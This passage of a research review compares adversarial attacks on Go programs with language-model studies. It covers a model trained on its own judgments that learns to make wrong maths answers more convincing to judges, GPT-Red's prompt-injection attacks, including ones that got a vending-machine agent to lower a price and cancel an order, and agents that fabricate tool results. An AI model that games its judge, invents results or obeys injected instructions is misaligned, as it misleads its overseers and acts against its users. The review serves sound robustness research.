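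Kuhn poker, the smallest game, is easy to check. Each player puts in one chip and receives one of three cards: a jack, a queen or a king. A player may bet one more chip, and the other must match it or fold. At full strength, the learned attacker makes the victim pass with a king and then fold if the opponent bets, even though a king always wins. It makes the victim bet with a queen, and with a jack it makes the victim pass and then match any bet. The victim has no decisions left. Against a perfect opponent, it loses two chips in three of the six possible deals, loses one chip in two, and wins one chip in the last, so its average result is

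(3 × (−2) + 2 × (−1) + 1) / 6 = −7/6, or about −1.17 chips per hand.

In Kujur's experiment the victim lost 0.98. No amount of training could have protected it from an opponent that knew how to take advantage.

A coverage gap is different because better play would fix it. KataGo, for example, could have saved its rings within the normal rules. The poker results are therefore weak evidence that self-play leaves such gaps, but better evidence that failures chosen to do harm can be much more damaging than the same number of random failures.

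The damage also varied with the game. In a chase on a 5 by 5 grid, removing one direction everywhere made no difference because the fleeing player took another route, but learned removal lowered the average score from 0.70 to −0.58. In a resource-collecting game, learned removal did only slightly more damage than random removal.

### Language models that learn to satisfy a judge

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) uses "self-play" to mean training a language model on its own judgments. The model wrote four answers to each school mathematics problem, then judged whether each answer was correct without seeing the official solution. Training made the model more likely to write answers like those it had accepted and less likely to write answers like those it had rejected. Zhou also compared the final answers with the official solutions but did not use this comparison in training.

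The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and made it answer without reasoning first in order to keep its accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent. The wrong answers had become more convincing, including to judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
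|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy hardly changed. The judge's reward therefore caused the inflation.

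How far the judge can be fooled depends on how often the model is wrong. If A is the share of correct answers, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and R the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

judge's pass rate − A = (1 − A) · F − A · R

A judge can overestimate a model's accuracy by at most the share of questions the model gets wrong. If the model is right 20 percent of the time, the gap can be as large as 80 percentage points. When the model could reason before answering, it started at 84 percent accuracy, which left room for a gap of 16 points, and the gap after training was about 9. On a test of factual questions where the model was already right 89 percent of the time, the judge did not overestimate its accuracy.

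The inflation did not appear in every run either. With Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, it appeared in three of five runs.

Telling the judge to recompute the answer helped little, since it still accepted 72 percent of the wrong answers. Making it write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one cut this to about 1 percent. The model could solve about 93 percent of the problems itself, but it had been relying on the proposed answer. Zhou then trained a model with a judge that had to solve each problem without seeing the proposed answer, and this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This method works only if the judge can solve the problem and the answers are easy to compare.

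As in Go, the writer and the evaluator shared mistakes that training did not correct. But the reward in this experiment was wrong, whereas Go's rules always give the right result at the end of a game, so the experiment is a poor test of whether gaps survive under perfect feedback. It is more relevant to tasks without reliable scoring, because training can find and reinforce the scorer's mistakes without any outside attacker.

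### Attackers and defenders trained together

OpenAI's results are the main evidence that training can make a system robust to attacks it was not trained on. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) studied prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. They trained a language model, GPT-Red, to find such attacks and used the attacks to train GPT-5.6.

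In each round of GPT-Red's training, a defending model gets an ordinary task and the attacker gets a harmful goal, such as obtaining private data from a simulated account. The attacker may change either one tool result that the defender receives or a few unprotected files, and it can test drafts on the defender before submitting one. Automatic checks reject changes that a real attacker could not make. Both models learn from rewards. The attacker earns one if the defender carries out the harmful goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes its original task.

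GPT-Red's training differed from the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, where one side stayed frozen while the other trained. Tseng and colleagues had suggested letting the victim keep learning during an attack, and had called for a greater variety of attacks. GPT-Red's training included both. When Wallace and colleagues used only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, but with several defenders it learned to look for each one's weaknesses.

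In smaller controlled runs, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust on held-out tests than those trained against fixed attackers. Later versions of the attacker were nearly always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so the two sides showed little sign of cycling through old strategies.

The full run used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then tested GPT-5.6 on attacks and settings that it had left out of training:

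| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| The more successful half of GPT-Red's attacks, after training on the less successful half | Resisted more than 50% |
| Datasets left out of training, and the whole field of coding agents | Resisted between 50% and 89% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from a 2025 competition | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Attacks written by people for that competition | Resisted all of them, after correction of one grading error |

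On one difficult category of direct attacks, the share resisted rose from 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 95.9 percent for GPT-5.6.

This is broader generalisation than any of the Go defences achieved. A Go program trained against nine generations of ring attacks still lost to a ring with a slightly different group inside it, whereas GPT-5.6 became more robust in a whole field left out of its attack training. This may be because a language model already has some idea of what an instruction is and who is entitled to give one. Training would then only have to teach it to apply that idea consistently, while KataGo had no existing concept of a closed ring.

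The comparison still lacks the most damaging test from Go, in which the attacker trained further against the defended system. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5. In the competition scenarios it could revise its attacks after seeing GPT-5.6's responses, but its weights stayed the same. The original Go adversary also did badly at first against a defended KataGo, but became dangerous again after training against that network. Training GPT-Red further against a frozen GPT-5.6 would show whether the same thing happens with language models.

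A low success rate can also be enough for a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 4 percent chance of success, 25 attempts would give a 64 percent chance of at least one success. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and the test left out protections that a finished product would add around the model.

GPT-Red also successfully attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including lowering a price and cancelling another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved". GPT-Red had less training on attacks that use images or develop over a long conversation.

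### Does the Go result carry over to AI agents?

AI agents use language models to carry out tasks in steps, for example by searching the web, editing files or running programs. Developers increasingly train them by reinforcement learning on such tasks. Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is hard to achieve in Go, it will probably be even harder in open-ended work.

Robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than in language models. The rules give a correct result for every finished game, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass. KataGo is also far stronger than any human, while language models remain uneven in ability. A perfect Go player doesn't have to trade ordinary strength for safety, because a move that is best under perfect play protects it against every opponent. But a language model agent may have to ignore some instructions in a document and follow others, so becoming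 more suspicious can make it less useful.

The coverage bound also suggests that similar gaps appear in other systems trained by reinforcement learning, because it depends on how often the relevant situations occur in training, not on the total number of games or tasks. An agent that can visit any website or use any program will encounter combinations of sites and programs that never occurred in training.

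But Go is also unusually favourable to an attacker. The adversary chooses every second move and can spend more than a hundred moves preparing a trap. Losing one large group can decide the game, with no chance to undo the mistake. Someone who attacks an agent through a web page usually controls much less of its surroundings, and an agent can often repeat a failed step or ask for help. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and suggest trying their attack on strong AI systems in other games and settings.

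#### Accidents and deliberate attacks

A trained adversary found the Go weakness after years of public use had not revealed it. A program can therefore work well for ordinary users and still be very vulnerable to someone who looks for its weaknesses.

The robot experiments show that unfamiliar behaviour is often harmless unless it has been selected to exploit the victim. Opponents that moved at random or did not move at all won less than 1 percent of games in sumo and in the blocking game. But they won as many as 30 to 50 percent in the penalty-kick game, so some victims failed even against opponents that were not designed to exploit them.

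The Go attack is thus a better model of deliberate attempts to make an agent fail than of an agent's encounter with an unusual website. Once a skilled attacker finds a method, others can learn it, as people did with the ring attack. To estimate how often agents fail by accident, researchers need tests with ordinary changes and faults.

#### Learning from a loss

KataGo could lose to the same attack repeatedly because its network was not updated between games. A person who lost a large ring of stones would probably be more careful in the next game.

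However, many deployed AI systems also have fixed weights. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems commonly test a model and then stop changing it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults. An agent might store notes about past failures, but its weights would stay the same until its developer trained it again.

An agent can still respond to a failure during a task. If a command returns an error, the message is added to the model's input before it chooses its next step. KataGo's search also reconsiders moves, but it relies on the same network that misjudged the ring. By the time it gets an outside signal that it is wrong, the position is usually hopeless.

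Language models start reinforcement learning with broad knowledge from human writing, whereas KataGo started with random moves. That knowledge may help them in situations their reinforcement learning did not cover. Experiments can show whether they use it and whether they respond sensibly to signs of failure.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train language models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time, then tested them in the other four. The five environments were an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game based on Minecraft (TextCraft), household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and a simple grid world (BabyAI).

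The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter model's scores changed, in points out of 100.

| Environment used for training | Change in that environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Averaged over the five training environments, the larger model gained about 41 points where it had trained and 3.4 points elsewhere. The smaller model gained about 51 and 3.3 points. Training carried over much better to harder tasks in the same environment. Training the larger model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

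Some skills did carry over. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because the model had learned to write better searches and pick out useful information from the results.

Training on BabyAI instead lowered the shopping score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on that list. This resembles David Wu's explanation of the ring weakness, in which KataGo learned a way of counting liberties that almost always worked in training. The shopping model's failure, though, appeared in an ordinary new environment, without an adversary searching for it.

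The models did not always change their approach when it failed. In one example, a model trained on ALFWorld kept repeating nearly identical searches, received the same results and never answered the question. The model trained on SearchQA also failed at first, but it made its searches more specific and recovered. Xi and colleagues used another language model to classify the errors. In every setting, more than 10 percent of the failures involved confirmation bias, meaning that the agent stuck to an early conclusion without checking it further.

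Reinforcement learning may leave a model with fewer alternatives to try. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) reports experiments on Sudoku and two puzzle games unfamiliar to the models. Training slightly raised the success rate of a single attempt but lowered the chance that at least one of eight attempts would succeed. The trained models apparently relied on fewer approaches, which would make it harder to recover when the preferred one failed.

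#### Training on more environments

The models in Xi and colleagues' main comparison were small and trained in a single environment, whereas developers of commercial agents use many. Training on several environments helped. After learning WebShop, the larger model learned TextCraft as well as a model trained only on TextCraft, and its WebShop score stayed almost unchanged. But adding BabyAI after TextCraft cut its WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0, so a model trained on several environments could still learn a habit in one that hurt its performance in another.

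Larger experiments suggest that the number of training environments matters a lot. In *Agent World Model* (2026), training on 10 artificial environments made an agent much worse, probably because it overfitted to them. Training on 100 made it much better, and training on 526 improved it further.

*Agent-World* (2026) reports a similar effect from training with up to 1,978 environments. The average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4 percent without this training to 38.5 percent, and the score on a web-search test rose from 7 to 47 percent. Most of the improvement came with the first 500 environments, and later gains were smaller.

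*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that training on more tasks in the same environment improves performance under one set of rules but does not generally teach an agent to adapt when the rules change. Go self-play had a similar problem, since millions of extra games added few of the positions that mattered. The agent experiments are more encouraging in one respect, because developers can create new environments automatically. *SPADE* (2026) describes a system that generated 3,255 tasks for agents working in a computer terminal, and training on more of them improved results on a separate terminal test.

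These scores measure average performance on new tasks. They support the view that variety makes agents more adaptable, but an agent could improve on every test and still have a weakness that only a trained attacker would find. KataGo's ordinary playing strength did not reveal its ring problem either.

### When tools fail

Ordinary failures test more directly whether an agent can recover. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) points out that common agent tests assume every tool responds correctly and on time. Real tools may hang or return a value that looks valid but is wrong. To make its faults realistic, the study matched them to problems reported in 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects. It concludes that a larger model alone does not make an agent tolerant of such faults.

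*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) injected faults into tools while agents were using them. Agents sometimes invented a result even when the tool returned a clear error message. Other faults gave no warning. If a tool silently cuts off part of its output, for example, the agent may treat the incomplete result as complete.

Asking an agent to reflect on its work does not reliably solve this. The same study describes an earlier experiment, ReliabilityBench, in which an agent designed to review its own attempts did worse than a simpler agent when faults were combined with other disturbances. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* instead proposes a monitor that checks what the tools returned before deciding how to recover. Like Zhou's judge, which had to solve a problem before looking at the proposed answer, the monitor does not rely on the agent's own account of whether it succeeded.

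These tests show that access to feedback does not guarantee recovery, which weakens one reason to expect agents to avoid KataGo's problem. They do not show that reinforcement learning caused the failures. To test that, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after training, as Xi and colleagues did, and introduce the same faults both times.
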